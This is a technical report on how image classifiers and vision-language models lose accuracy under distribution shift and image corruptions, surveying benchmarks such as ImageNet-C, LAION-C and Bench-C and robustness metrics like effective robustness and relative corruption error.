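# Robustness of Multimodal Models to Distribution Shift and Image Augmentation, and Domain-Adversarial Training as a Remedy

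## Image models, vision-language models and the shifts they meet

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. It happens often with images. A camera moves during the exposure, a website compresses an upload, a hospital buys a new scanner, or someone draws an animal instead of photographing it. Accuracy usually falls, sometimes slightly and sometimes enough to make the model useless. Researchers have tried to limit the loss with broader training data, automatic changes to the training images, and domain-adversarial training, which trains a network to produce internal features from which a second network cannot identify the source of an image.

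The running example in this report is a classifier that has learned from labelled photographs to name the animal in a picture, and is then given pencil sketches and out-of-focus photographs. A person has little trouble with either, but the classifier may do much worse. Training on a wider range of images does not eliminate the problem. Feng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Domain Adaptation and Generalization in the Era of CLIP*, tested CLIP, a model trained on images from across the web, on DomainNet, a collection that shows the same categories in six styles. CLIP named 81.7% of the photographs correctly and 58.6% of the sketches. A second comparison in the same paper gives 64.2% for the sketches, which still leaves a wide gap.

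### From a picture to features

An image encoder turns a grid of pixels into vectors, lists of numbers that later parts of the model can compute on. The usual design today is the Vision Transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). It cuts the picture into square patches. A 224 × 224 pixel picture with 16 × 16 pixel patches gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches, each holding 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector, and the encoder adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position. The encoder also inserts one extra vector, which belongs to no patch, into the sequence. The sequence passes through a stack of layers (12 to 32 in the original models), where self-attention updates each vector with information from all the others. By the last layer, the extra vector contains information from the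 entire picture and serves as the feature, the internal vector on which the model bases its prediction.

A classifier adds only a small layer that converts the feature into a score for each class. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) writes the whole model as f = w ∘ φ, where φ computes the feature and w predicts the class from it. This notation is useful because domain-adversarial training acts on φ.

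Sketches cause difficulty largely because every weight in φ was learned from photographs. A patch of fur in a photograph contains hundreds of slightly different colour values, while the same patch in a pencil drawing is mostly white paper with a line through it. Changes of size and position can also matter. Convolutional networks, the older encoders, apply the same small filters everywhere in the picture, which makes them less sensitive to position. A Vision Transformer has to learn nearly all spatial relations from data. A larger picture yields more patches than the model has position vectors for, so Dosovitskiy and colleagues had to interpolate new ones.

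### Classifying by comparison with text

A vision-language model takes both images and text. One family, the contrastive models, maps each image and each text to a single vector and learns to bring matching pairs together. CLIP is the standard case. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet, in batches of N = 32,768 pairs. For every batch the model computes the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of each image with each text, N × N values in all. With vᵢ for the image vectors and tⱼ for the text vectors, the loss for the images is

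−(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(cos(vᵢ, tᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(vᵢ, tⱼ)/τ) ].

The loss is small when each image lies closer to its own text than to the other 32,767. A second term does the same for each text against the images, and training minimizes the average of the two. The temperature τ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss.

The trained model can classify images "zero-shot", meaning without further training. The user writes one sentence per class, such as "A photo of a dog." and "A photo of a cat.", and the text encoder turns the sentence for each class k into a vector tₖ. The probability of class k for an image with vector v is exp(cos(v, tₖ)/τ) divided by the sum of the same expression over all classes. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images.

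The formula also shows that a small change in the cosines can change the answer. Radford and colleagues capped the scaling factor 1/τ at 100. At that cap, cosines of 0.28 with "dog" and 0.25 with "cat" give odds of e³, about 20 to 1, in favor of "dog". If blur moves the image vector so that the two cosines swap, the odds become about 20 to 1 in favor of "cat".

Since the class vectors come from text, rewording a prompt changes the classifier. Feng and colleagues added the style of the images to the prompt and raised CLIP's average over five non-photographic DomainNet styles from 51.3% to 54.3%. The gain for sketches was 1.6 points. Part of the original loss therefore came from the text rather than the image vector, though evidently not most of it.

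### Passing visual tokens to a language model

Generative multimodal models answer in text. Most have three parts connected in sequence, as *Vision Inference Former* (2026) describes. An image encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors. A connector, usually a small network, maps those vectors to the width of the language model's input. The language model receives them in one sequence with the vectors of the user's text and generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The vectors that represent patches of the image are called visual tokens. A generative model keeps hundreds of them, and the language model can use each one, whereas CLIP reduces the image to a single vector.

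Models differ in how they convert pictures into tokens, and some of these differences affect robustness. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a connector that merges each 2 × 2 block of encoder outputs into one visual token. Each token then covers 32 × 32 pixels, according to *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026), so a picture of 1,024 × 768 pixels becomes 32 × 24 = 768 tokens. Gemma 3 uses a fixed size of 896 × 896 pixels, which makes 4,096 patches that the model averages down to 256 visual tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Its successor, Gemma 4, resizes each picture, roughly keeping its proportions, so that the number of tokens fits under a chosen limit between 70 and 1,120. A user's photograph has therefore been resampled once before it reaches the encoder, in addition to any earlier resizing.

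Not every vision-language model still has a separate image encoder. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter version that replaces the 550-million-parameter image encoder with a single 35-million-parameter linear map, which feeds patches of 48 × 48 pixels to the language model. Such a model has no obvious boundary between the image feature and the language processing, which complicates any method that acts on φ.

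### What changes when a distribution shifts

An input x, here an image, has a label y. The training data come from a distribution p(x, y), and the data the model is used on come from another, q(x, y). Each distribution can be factored in two ways, shown here for p: p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y). The factor p(x) is how common each image is, and p(y|x) is the probability of each label for a given image. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) derives the standard kinds of shift by letting one factor in a product differ between p and q while the other stays the same.

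In covariate shift, the distribution of images changes but the relation between image and label does not, so q(x) ≠ p(x) while q(y|x) = p(y|x). The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that is trained on photographs and tested on cartoons. In label shift, the class frequencies change, so q(y) ≠ p(y), but the images within each class look the same as before. For example, if the classifier is trained on equal numbers of cats and dogs and then used at a boarding kennel, nearly every picture will show a dog, but the dogs will look like those in training. In the third case, often called concept shift, the relation between input and label changes, so q(y|x) ≠ p(y|x). The textbook's example is the word for a soft drink, which varies across the United States, so the same can of cola has a different correct label in another region.

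No method can handle all of these shifts without assuming that something stays constant, as a short argument in the textbook shows. If the images stay exactly the same but every label flips, so that each "cat" is now a "dog", the unlabelled images are identical to those from before the flip, and no algorithm could use them to detect the change.

The usual definition of covariate shift does not fully work for photographs and sketches. It compares p(y|x) with q(y|x) at the same x, but hardly any sketch is pixel for pixel a possible photograph, and p(y|x) is undefined where the training distribution gives an image zero probability. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) raises this objection to the usual definitions. It proposes pairing training inputs with test inputs by optimal transport, which moves one distribution onto the other with the least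 total movement, and comparing the labels within each pair. In practice, people use "the labelling rule stays the same" more loosely, to mean that a person would give the same name to a drawing and a photograph of a dog. Qiu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift*, use another definition, a change in p(x|y). This suits the running example rather well, because the change is in how a dog looks, given that it is a dog.

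The classic correction for covariate shift weights each training example by q(x)/p(x), so that examples typical of the new data count for more. The ratio can be estimated by training a second classifier to tell training inputs from unlabelled new ones. However, the weight is infinite where p(x) is zero, and reweighting photographs cannot produce a sketch. Domain-adversarial training keeps the second classifier but changes the features until it can no longer tell the two sets of inputs apart.

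### Corruptions, geometry, style and domain

The formulas do not describe how the image has changed. Corruptions such as noise, blur, fog and compression degrade an image without changing what it shows. The out-of-focus photographs in the running example are corrupted in this way. Geometric changes such as rotation, shearing and mirroring move the content around and may destroy hardly any information, but they can change the correct answer. A mirrored photograph of a dog still shows a dog, but the original label is wrong if the question is whether the dog stands left of the chair.

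A change of style or scene gives a different picture of the same kind of thing. Sketches and paintings are changes of style, and an unusual viewpoint or background is a change of scene. No filter can recover an original photograph, because these pictures were not made by altering one.

A domain is a set of data from one source or in one style, such as photographs, sketches or images from one hospital. A change of domain can combine several kinds of shift. Two hospitals can differ in their scanners, which affect how the images look (covariate shift), in their patients, which affect how common each disease is (label shift), and in their diagnostic habits, which affect what the labels mean (concept shift). Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz make a related distinction among their benchmark datasets. In most of them, the domain changes the images and probably leaves the mapping from image to label unchanged.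 The exception is Colored MNIST, a set of tinted handwritten digits in which the link between colour and label differs from domain to domain.

The boundaries between these groups are partly a matter of convention. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) classes elastic distortion, which stretches and squeezes small regions, as a "digital" corruption. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) classes it as geometric and puts changes of resolution in a separate group. Whether a model is called "robust to corruptions" depends on such choices.

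### Image augmentation as test and as training

Image augmentation is an automatic change to an image, such as a rotation, a crop, a colour change or added noise. It is used both to test trained models and to train new ones. To test models, Saxena and colleagues apply 49 kinds of augmentation to the images in existing question sets, leave the questions unchanged, and record how many answers are wrong. In training, augmentation makes the data more varied. The network receives a differently altered copy of each image every time, with the label unchanged, which encourages it to ignore the alteration. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz train with random crops, horizontal flips and colour changes, and convert one image in ten to greyscale. CLIP was trained with random square crops as the only augmentation, presumably because its 400 million training pairs were already varied enough.

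Using the same image change for both training and testing weakens the test. If our animal classifier trains on blurred photographs, its accuracy on photographs with the same blur is no longer a good measure of how it handles unfamiliar damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore discourage training on the corruptions in their test set and ask anyone who does so to disclose it, but they allow cropping, mirroring and other kinds of distortion. The distinction is a little arbitrary, as they partly concede, because cropping overlaps with the shifts of position that they also test.

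### What data a method may use

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average error on the pooled labelled training data, (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where ℓ measures the error on one example. The standard setting for ERM assumes that the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. Domain adaptation and domain generalization drop that assumption, and they differ in what information a method may use about the target, the domain where the model will be deployed.

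| Setting | Data available in training | The running example, tested on sketches |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised learning | Labelled data, assumed to resemble the test data | Labelled photographs, with the difference ignored |
| Domain adaptation | Labelled source data and some target data, usually unlabelled | Labelled photographs and a pile of unlabelled sketches |
| Domain generalization | Labelled data from one or more source domains, nothing from the target | Labelled photographs, paintings and cartoons |

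Ordinary training remains possible in all three rows. Someone with photographs, paintings and cartoons can pool them, and any special method has to beat that baseline. Domain-adversarial training began in the setting of the second row. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) used labelled source data and unlabelled target data. Others applied the method to the third row, where the second network tries to tell the source domains apart.

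The distinction is less clear for large pretrained models. Feng and colleagues argue that CLIP's training set is effectively a huge mixture of source domains. If it contained many sketches, sketches are not an unseen domain for CLIP in the table's sense, even if the fine-tuning data contains none.

### Two meanings of "adversarial"

In most writing on robustness, an adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered, often invisibly, to make a particular model fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich define adversarial robustness as accuracy under the worst small change to an image, which is the minimum of P(f(x + δ) = y) over all changes δ below some size. They define corruption robustness as average accuracy over changes that occur in the world, such as fog, which are not aimed at any particular model. Crafted attacks and adversarial training, a defence that trains models on attacked images,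 are not covered here.

Domain-adversarial training sets two parts of one system against each other. A domain discriminator learns to predict the domain from the features, while the network that computes the features learns to prevent this and still serve the main task. Ganin and colleagues achieve this with a gradient reversal layer, which flips the sign of the discriminator's training signal on its way back to the features. They note the similarity to the generative adversarial networks of Goodfellow and colleagues (2014), in which one network produces artificial samples and another learns to distinguish them from real data. Domain-adversarial training does not involve adversarial attacks and gives a model no particular protection against them.

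## How robustness to a shift is measured

To measure a model's robustness to a shift, researchers run the trained model on two sets of inputs, one like its training data and one shifted, and compare the scores. Protocols differ in how they produce the shifted set and in how they combine the two scores into one number. The method of combining the scores can reverse the ranking of two models.

### Corruption error on ImageNet-C

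The standard protocol for corruptions comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich. Their test set, ImageNet-C, consists of damaged copies of the ImageNet validation photographs. They wrote programs for 15 corruptions in four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

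Each of the 15 corruptions has five severities, which gives 75 damaged versions of every photograph, all with the original label. Where possible, the damage also varies between images, so the fog pattern, for example, differs from one photograph to the next. The files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with added noise also has slight compression damage.

For a model that has not trained on these corruptions, let E(s,c) be the error rate on corruption c at severity s. The model's corruption error is

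CE(c) = Σₛ E(s,c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s,c),

where both sums run over the five severities. AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, serves as a yardstick because some corruptions hide the object more than others do. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values, in percent. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a later and much more accurate convolutional network, scored 76.7, with values from 57 for brightness to 89 for frosted glass.

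That looks like progress in robustness, but ResNet-50 also makes fewer mistakes on clean photographs: 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%, or 55 on the same scale. Corruption therefore cost it a good part of its lead. To separate the two effects, Hendrycks and Dietterich defined a relative corruption error, which subtracts each network's clean error from all its corrupted errors before dividing:

Relative CE(c) = Σₛ [E(s,c) − E_clean] / Σₛ [E_AlexNet(s,c) − E_AlexNet,clean].

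The two measures can rank models differently. Suppose the reference network misclassifies 40% of clean images and 80% of corrupted ones, while model A's error rate rises from 35% to 60% and model B's from 15% to 50%. B has the better corruption error, 50/80 = 62.5% against 75% for A, but A has the better relative corruption error, 25/40 = 62.5% against 87.5% for B. B is the better choice for deployment because it makes fewer mistakes in both conditions. The relative measure is more useful for judging whether a design resists corruption, apart from its accuracy on clean images. By that measure, Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no improvement from AlexNet to ResNet.

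An mCE is hard to interpret without knowing its reference model. Saxena and colleagues apply the formula to generative models that answer multiple-choice questions about images, using the tested model with the lowest clean accuracy as the reference. This is Gemma-3-12B on MMBench, a broad set of questions about what a picture shows, and Molmo2-8B on MMMU-Pro, a set of harder questions from academic subjects. Their scores cannot be compared with ImageNet-C scores or between the two question sets.

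### Test sets of unaltered images

Measuring robustness to changes in style or scene requires new images. Five widely used test sets keep ImageNet's class names but use images that were not altered for the test.

| Test set | Source of the images | Main change from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | A fresh collection that reproduces the original test set | Small differences in selection |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sculptures and other renditions | Style and material |
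| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches | Little colour or texture |
| ImageNet-A | Web photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified | Difficulty, especially for that network |
| ObjectNet | Photographs of objects in many scenes | Viewpoint and background |

Some of these sets cover only part of ImageNet's 1,000 classes: ObjectNet shares 113 with it, and ImageNet-A has 200. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore computed each model's standard accuracy on the matching classes alone. Otherwise the difference between the two scores would partly reflect whether those classes were easier or harder than the rest. They also used only natural test sets whose labels people had reviewed, so that a perfect classifier would lose almost no accuracy. There is direct evidence of this for ImageNetV2, whose images people classify about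 as well as the originals.

ImageNet-A needs separate treatment because its creators selected images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 on standard ImageNet score near chance on ImageNet-A, while among more accurate models, ImageNet-A accuracy rises steeply with standard accuracy. The slope changes at ResNet-50 because that model was used to select the images.

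A good score on ImageNet-C is weak evidence of robustness on these sets. Across 204 models and 213 test conditions, Taori and colleagues found that robustness to synthetic changes was at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones. In the running example, a classifier that is accurate on images with defocus blur may still fail on sketches, so the researcher has to test both.

### Effective robustness

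Models that are more accurate on standard test data usually do better on shifted data too, even without any special resistance to the shift. Effective robustness, which Taori and colleagues introduced, measures how far a model's accuracy on shifted data exceeds the level expected from its standard accuracy.

The procedure starts with many baseline models that have had no special robustness treatment, 78 in the original study. For each one, the researcher records accuracy on the standard set, x, and on the shifted set, y. Both go through the logit function, logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)), the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. This stretches the scale near 0 and 1, where accuracy has little room to move: a rise from 90% to 95% covers the same distance as one from 50% to about 68%. On these axes the baseline models fall close to a straight line, logit(y) = w·logit(x) + b. Transforming back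 gives the expected accuracy under the shift,

β(x) = expit(w·logit(x) + b),

where expit is the inverse of logit. A model's effective robustness is ρ = y − β(x), its vertical distance from the curve in percentage points. Taori and colleagues report that the line explains practically all the variation between baseline models on ImageNetV2 (r² = 1.00) and 95% of it on ObjectNet.

In a made-up example, let w = 1 and b = −ln 2, so that the shift halves the odds of a correct answer. A model with 75% standard accuracy has odds of 3 to 1. The line predicts odds of 1.5 to 1 under the shift, or 60% accuracy. If the model reaches 66%, its effective robustness is 6 points. A second model has 90% standard accuracy, so its predicted odds fall from 9 to 4.5, which is 81.8% accuracy. It reaches 82%, so its effective robustness is about zero. The second model is 16 points more accurate under the shift,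 and its accuracy drops slightly less (8 points against 9). Only the comparison with the line shows that the first model is notably more accurate under the shift than its standard accuracy predicts. Real gains tend to be smaller. Among accurate models tested on shifts between datasets, the standouts that Taori and colleagues list gained one to two points.

A training method with a positive ρ may still not be worth using, because it may lower both accuracies and still leave the model above the line. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, τ, which is the accuracy under shift with the method minus the accuracy under shift without it. Their test on video frames scores a model on the worst frame in a short stretch of nearly identical ones. On one such set, networks trained on attacked images were on average 6.7 points more accurate than their standard accuracy predicted (ρ = 6.7),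 but the ResNet-50 versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50 (τ = −8.5).

The fit can mislead when the models have different training data. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared networks trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a collection of 15 million captioned images. The shifted test set was ImageNetV2. With ImageNet accuracy as the standard score, the YFCC models mostly lay above the ImageNet models and so looked more robust. When the standard score came from a test set of YFCC images, the ImageNet models looked more robust instead.

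The cause is a mismatch between a model's training data and the "standard" test. In the made-up case, a model that scores 80% on the standard test has a predicted accuracy of 66.7% under the shift. Suppose a model trained on different data also reaches 66.7% under the shift but scores only 75% on the standard test, because that test is somewhat unlike its training data. Its predicted accuracy under the shift is 60%, so its measured robustness is 6.7 points, entirely because of its poor standard score.

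Shi and colleagues correct for this with two standard test sets, one for each source of training data. The line becomes a plane:

β(x₁, x₂) = expit(w₁·logit(x₁) + w₂·logit(x₂) + b).

They tested the correction on 148 models trained on ImageNet, on CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes) or on mixtures of both. On CIFAR-10.2, a shifted test set for the same ten classes, the ImageNet models had an average effective robustness of 3.9 points when the fit used only CIFAR-10 accuracy, and 0.6 points when it used both ImageNet and CIFAR-10 accuracy. The average prediction error also fell, from 2.2 points to just under 1. The correction also shrinks the apparent advantage of CLIP-like models. However, it requires a test set that matches each training source and enough trained models to fit the plane. Nobody can build a matching test set for a commercial model whose training data is secret.

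### Scores for models that use text

Tasks that combine images and text have many different scores, so Qiu and colleagues proposed a ratio that works with most of them. Their MultiModal Impact score (MMI) is

MMI = (s_c − s_p) / s_c,

where s_c is the score on clean inputs and s_p the average score on perturbed ones. They applied it, for example, to retrieval, where a model has to find the caption that belongs to an image and the image that belongs to a caption. The score there is the sum of six percentages: how often the right item is among the first 1, 5 or 10 results, in each direction. CLIP without further training scored 533.7 out of a possible 600 on Flickr30K, a set of captioned photographs, and an average of 499.2 after 17 kinds of image perturbation. Its MMI is 34.5/533.7, or 6.5%.

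A second measure covers models that generate images from text. The Missing Object Rate (MOR) tests what happens when the caption, and not a picture, has been damaged. Qiu and colleagues had Stable Diffusion, an image generator, draw pictures from original and perturbed captions, and ran an object detector over both sets to look for the objects known to belong to each caption. With N_GT detections for the original captions and N_P for the perturbed ones,

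MOR = (N_P − N_GT) / N_GT.

A negative missing object rate (MOR) means that objects are missing, despite the name. Replacing characters in the captions gave an MOR of −13.25% in one setting, but this became −6.60% when Qiu and colleagues lowered the detector's confidence threshold from 0.7 to 0.5. MOR depends on the detector as well as the generator, so values are comparable only at the same threshold.

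MMI has a weakness in multiple-choice tests, because a model can answer some questions without the picture. It may guess, or the wording may give the answer away. Dividing by the full clean score counts these answers as if they depended on vision. Saxena and colleagues therefore run each model once more with the image removed, and define visual gain as

VG = Acc_clean − Acc_no image.

Relative corruption error (RCE) is the drop in accuracy Δ as a percentage of that gain: RCE = 100 × Δ/VG. It has little in common with the ImageNet-C metric of the same name. At 100%, the model is only as accurate with the corrupted image as with no image, and above 100% it is less accurate.

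Qwen3-VL-8B answers 90.2% of the MMBench questions correctly with clean images. Its visual gain is 48.2 points, so it answers 42.0% correctly with no image. The most harmful of the 133 image changes lowers its accuracy by 30.2 points, to 60.0%. Its relative corruption error is 30.2/48.2, so it loses about 63% of the benefit of seeing the image. MMI divides the same drop by the clean accuracy, which gives 30.2/90.2, or 33%.

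This ratio becomes less stable as the visual gain shrinks. On MMMU-Pro, the same model has a visual gain of 11.4 points, so a worst drop of 9.0 points gives a relative corruption error of 79%. That is higher than on MMBench, although the drop is less than a third as large. Saxena and colleagues used 532 MMMU-Pro questions, so the sampling error on an accuracy near 35% is about two points either way, which can change a ratio with a denominator of 11.4 considerably.

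Averages can also obscure large losses. The mean relative corruption error of Qwen3-VL-8B over all 133 changes on MMBench is only 5.2%, despite the 63%. Saxena and colleagues therefore also report the share of changes that reduce a model's accuracy by more than a tenth of its clean accuracy. For this model, the share is 5.3%, or 7 of the 133 changes. An image pipeline that routinely applies one of those seven could therefore see a large drop in accuracy despite the low average.

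### Questions that separate models

Some questions contribute nothing to a robustness test because every model gives the same answer however the image is changed. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Corruption Robustness of LVLMs*, argue that such questions dominate existing question sets and hide differences between models. For example, if answers can change on only a fifth of the questions, a ten-point difference between two models on that fifth becomes two points over the whole set.

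Their benchmark, Bench-C, keeps the questions on which answers vary. They drew about 4,000 candidates from six existing sets and applied 19 corruptions at five severities. Three small models answered every version. For each model and corruption, Sui and colleagues compute how mixed the five answers are, with the Gini impurity

G = (1 − Σₖ πₖ²) / (1 − 1/K),

where πₖ is the share of answers that went to option k and K is the number of options. Five identical answers give G = 0. With four options, three answers of "A" and two of "B" give (1 − 0.36 − 0.16)/0.75 = 0.64. The average over models and corruptions is the question's discriminative power. They discarded questions with a value of zero, ranked the rest by this value plus a bonus for differing from questions already chosen, and kept those above the mean. That left 849 questions, about a fifth of the pool, and 80,655 corrupted images.

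This makes Bench-C better for ranking models than for estimating how often they fail in use, because it excludes many of the stable questions that users would also ask. The rankings also need careful interpretation, because a model with low clean accuracy has less to lose. Among 13 models, Qwen2.5-VL had the highest clean accuracy (66.7%) and the largest loss (11.5 points), while Emu3-Chat had the lowest clean accuracy (35.2%) and lost only 4.1 points. Sui and colleagues interpret this pattern as a sign that more accurate models are more fragile. But if questions typically have four options, chance accuracy is 25%, and Emu3-Chat lost about 40% of its margin over chance, compared with about 28% for Qwen2.5-VL.

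Accuracy also misses changes in confidence. A model that picks the right option with probability 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the blurred one has lost something, though its answer still counts as correct. Sui and colleagues measure this with a Robustness Alignment Score. It combines the change in uncertainty, ΔS (based on the entropy of the option probabilities), with the change in calibration error, ΔC, where the calibration error is the gap between the model's confidence and 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one:

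RAS = −ΔC − [ΔC]₊[−ΔS]₊ − [ΔS]₊[−ΔC]₊,

where [z]₊ is z if positive and 0 otherwise. The second term penalizes a model that becomes surer while its confidence fits its answers less well, and the third one that hesitates although the fit has improved. The score can change the order of models. Falcon2-VLM lost less accuracy than mPLUG-Owl3 (4.0 points against 4.9) but had the worse RAS (−0.067 against −0.059).

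### Leaving out one domain

The tests described so far evaluate models that are already trained. Domain generalization methods change how a model is trained, so testing them requires control over the training data. The usual protocol is leave-one-domain-out. If a dataset contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the researcher trains four models, each on three of the domains, and tests each model on the domain left out of its training. Researchers need to report all four accuracies along with their average, because the average can hide a loss on sketches that is offset by a gain on cartoons.

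Each of those four models has hyperparameters, settings that researchers choose before training, such as the learning rate or, in domain-adversarial training, the weight of the discriminator's signal. Researchers try several combinations and keep one, and how they choose it affects the result. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz distinguish three selection rules. Under the first, researchers set aside part of each training domain and pick the settings with the best accuracy on that data. Under the second, they withhold one whole training domain at a time, pick the settings that do best on the withheld domains, and retrain on all the training domains. Under the third, they pick the settings that do best on data from the test domain.

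Suppose a small discriminator weight gives 95% accuracy on the set-aside photographs, paintings and cartoons and 70% on sketches, while a large weight gives 92% and 76%. The first rule picks the small weight, so the reported accuracy on sketches is 70%. The third picks the large weight, so it is 76%. Applying the third rule to a new method and the first to the baseline could therefore produce a six-point gain that comes entirely from the difference in rules. The third rule also uses labelled target data, which is unavailable in domain generalization by definition. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore regard a method without a selection rule as incomplete.

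Corruption tests carry the same risk, since tuning on the test corruptions leaks information about them even if the model never trains on them. Hendrycks and Dietterich provide one extra corruption for each of their four groups, which can be used for tuning instead.

### Corruptions that the web does not contain

ImageNet-C rests on the assumption that its corruptions are absent from the model's training data. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that this was reasonable for networks trained on ImageNet alone but no longer holds for models trained on web data, because the web is full of blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. They searched LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, and easily found examples resembling each of ImageNet-C's four groups of corruptions. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore reflect familiarity with the corruptions.

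Their replacement, LAION-C, uses six artificial distortions that they expect to be rare even online:

- Mosaic rebuilds the picture from small tiles, each of them another picture of similar colour.
- Glitched shifts strips of the image sideways, displaces the colour channels and adds horizontal lines.
- Vertical Lines redraws the picture as bent vertical strokes in its original colours.
- Geometric Shapes covers it with overlapping circles, squares and stars.
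- Stickers pastes patches of other images over it.
- Luminance Checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate cells of a grid.

Each distortion has five intensities. Li and colleagues set the highest so that either people or a mid-sized Vision Transformer would do no better than chance. To make comparison with people practical, they merged 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat and chair, with 273 photographs each. The full set has about 131,000 distorted images.

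Li and colleagues use two measurements to show that LAION-C images are further from web data than ImageNet-C images. The first is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of CLIP features between image sets and is larger when the sets are less similar. The distance from LAION is about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. The second is difficulty. Accuracy on ImageNet-C has levelled off among current models, while accuracy on LAION-C is lower and varies much more. Difficulty alone is weak evidence, because a distortion can make an image hard simply by destroying the object. To test for this, they fine-tuned a large Vision Transformer on more than 336,000 images with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 24.6% to 67.4% on Stickers, from 45.2% to 80.6% on Mosaic and from 51.2% to 93.6% on Vertical Lines. The distorted images therefore retain enough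 information for a model to use, though possibly not the information that a person would use.

The human results come from 19 people with normal vision, who completed 11,400 trials in total. In each trial, they saw a distorted image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They received a bonus for good results. The best of 58 vision models roughly matched the best person on Mosaic, Glitched and Vertical Lines, although people were still ahead at the strongest level of Vertical Lines. The best model was far ahead on the other three distortions. A few years earlier, people had clearly outperformed models in this kind of test.

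The comparison uses the best model and the best person for each distortion, so it does not describe typical models. People still beat most models on Mosaic and Glitched images. People and models also fail on different images. Li and colleagues measure the overlap in mistakes with a coefficient that is 1 when two observers err on exactly the same images and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Between people and models, it ranged from 0 to 0.4.

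## How much vision-language models lose under corruptions and augmentations

Vision-language models keep most of their accuracy under most image changes but lose a great deal under a few. In 2022, Qiu and colleagues found that CLIP lost an average of 6.5% of its retrieval score, and that zoom blur (radial streaks from a lens zooming during the exposure) was the most harmful change across the models they tested. Later benchmarks have mostly tested generative models on questions about images. They cover more kinds of change, and some individual losses are much larger.

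The most detailed results come from a March 2026 preprint by Saxena and colleagues, which tests 11 open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. The version presented at ICML later that year extended the test to 15 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, and reported the same headline losses. The detailed figures below come from the preprint. Unless otherwise noted, averages cover the nine models that answer without first writing out their reasoning.

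### A few changes do most of the damage

On MMBench, models lost no more than one percentage point under roughly 64% to 90% of the 42 mild changes, depending on the model. At the strongest setting, the loss was still one point or less for about a quarter of the combinations of model and change, but more than ten points for a tenth of them. The table gives the losses in points for seven changes, averaged over the three model sizes tested in each of two families.

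| Change | Qwen3-VL, mild | medium | strong | InternVL3.5, mild | medium | strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | 2.3 | 13.1 | 28.7 | 3.8 | 17.6 | 30.6 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.8 | 6.0 | 25.3 | 0.8 | 7.9 | 26.3 |
| Zoom blur | 0.6 | 4.7 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 7.2 | 13.4 |
| Glass blur | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 9.8 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Pixelation | 0.2 | 0.4 | 6.1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 13.0 |
| Shot noise | 0.6 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 12.4 |
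| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

How bad a picture looks is a poor predictor of how many answers a model gets wrong. The strongest darkening leaves a tenth of the original brightness and lowers accuracy by an average of 1.6 points. Mild glass blur looks far less drastic but lowers it by 8.1. The darkened picture still has about 26 of its 256 brightness levels, and its edges have not moved. Glass blur swaps neighbouring pixels, which makes edges ragged. Saxena and colleagues suspect that this displacement matters because the image encoder processes the picture in small patches. The defocus blur in the running example is much less harmful. On MMBench, it is not among the five most harmful changes for any of the nine models, at any strength.

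Glass blur also does less harm at the stronger settings. The benchmark sets its strength by the width of a smoothing filter, so the extra smoothing may partly hide the swapped pixels. A stronger setting causes a smaller loss than a weaker one in 30% of the mild-to-strong series on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. Many of these reversals probably mean little, because most losses are under one point, which is at most eight of the 869 MMBench questions.

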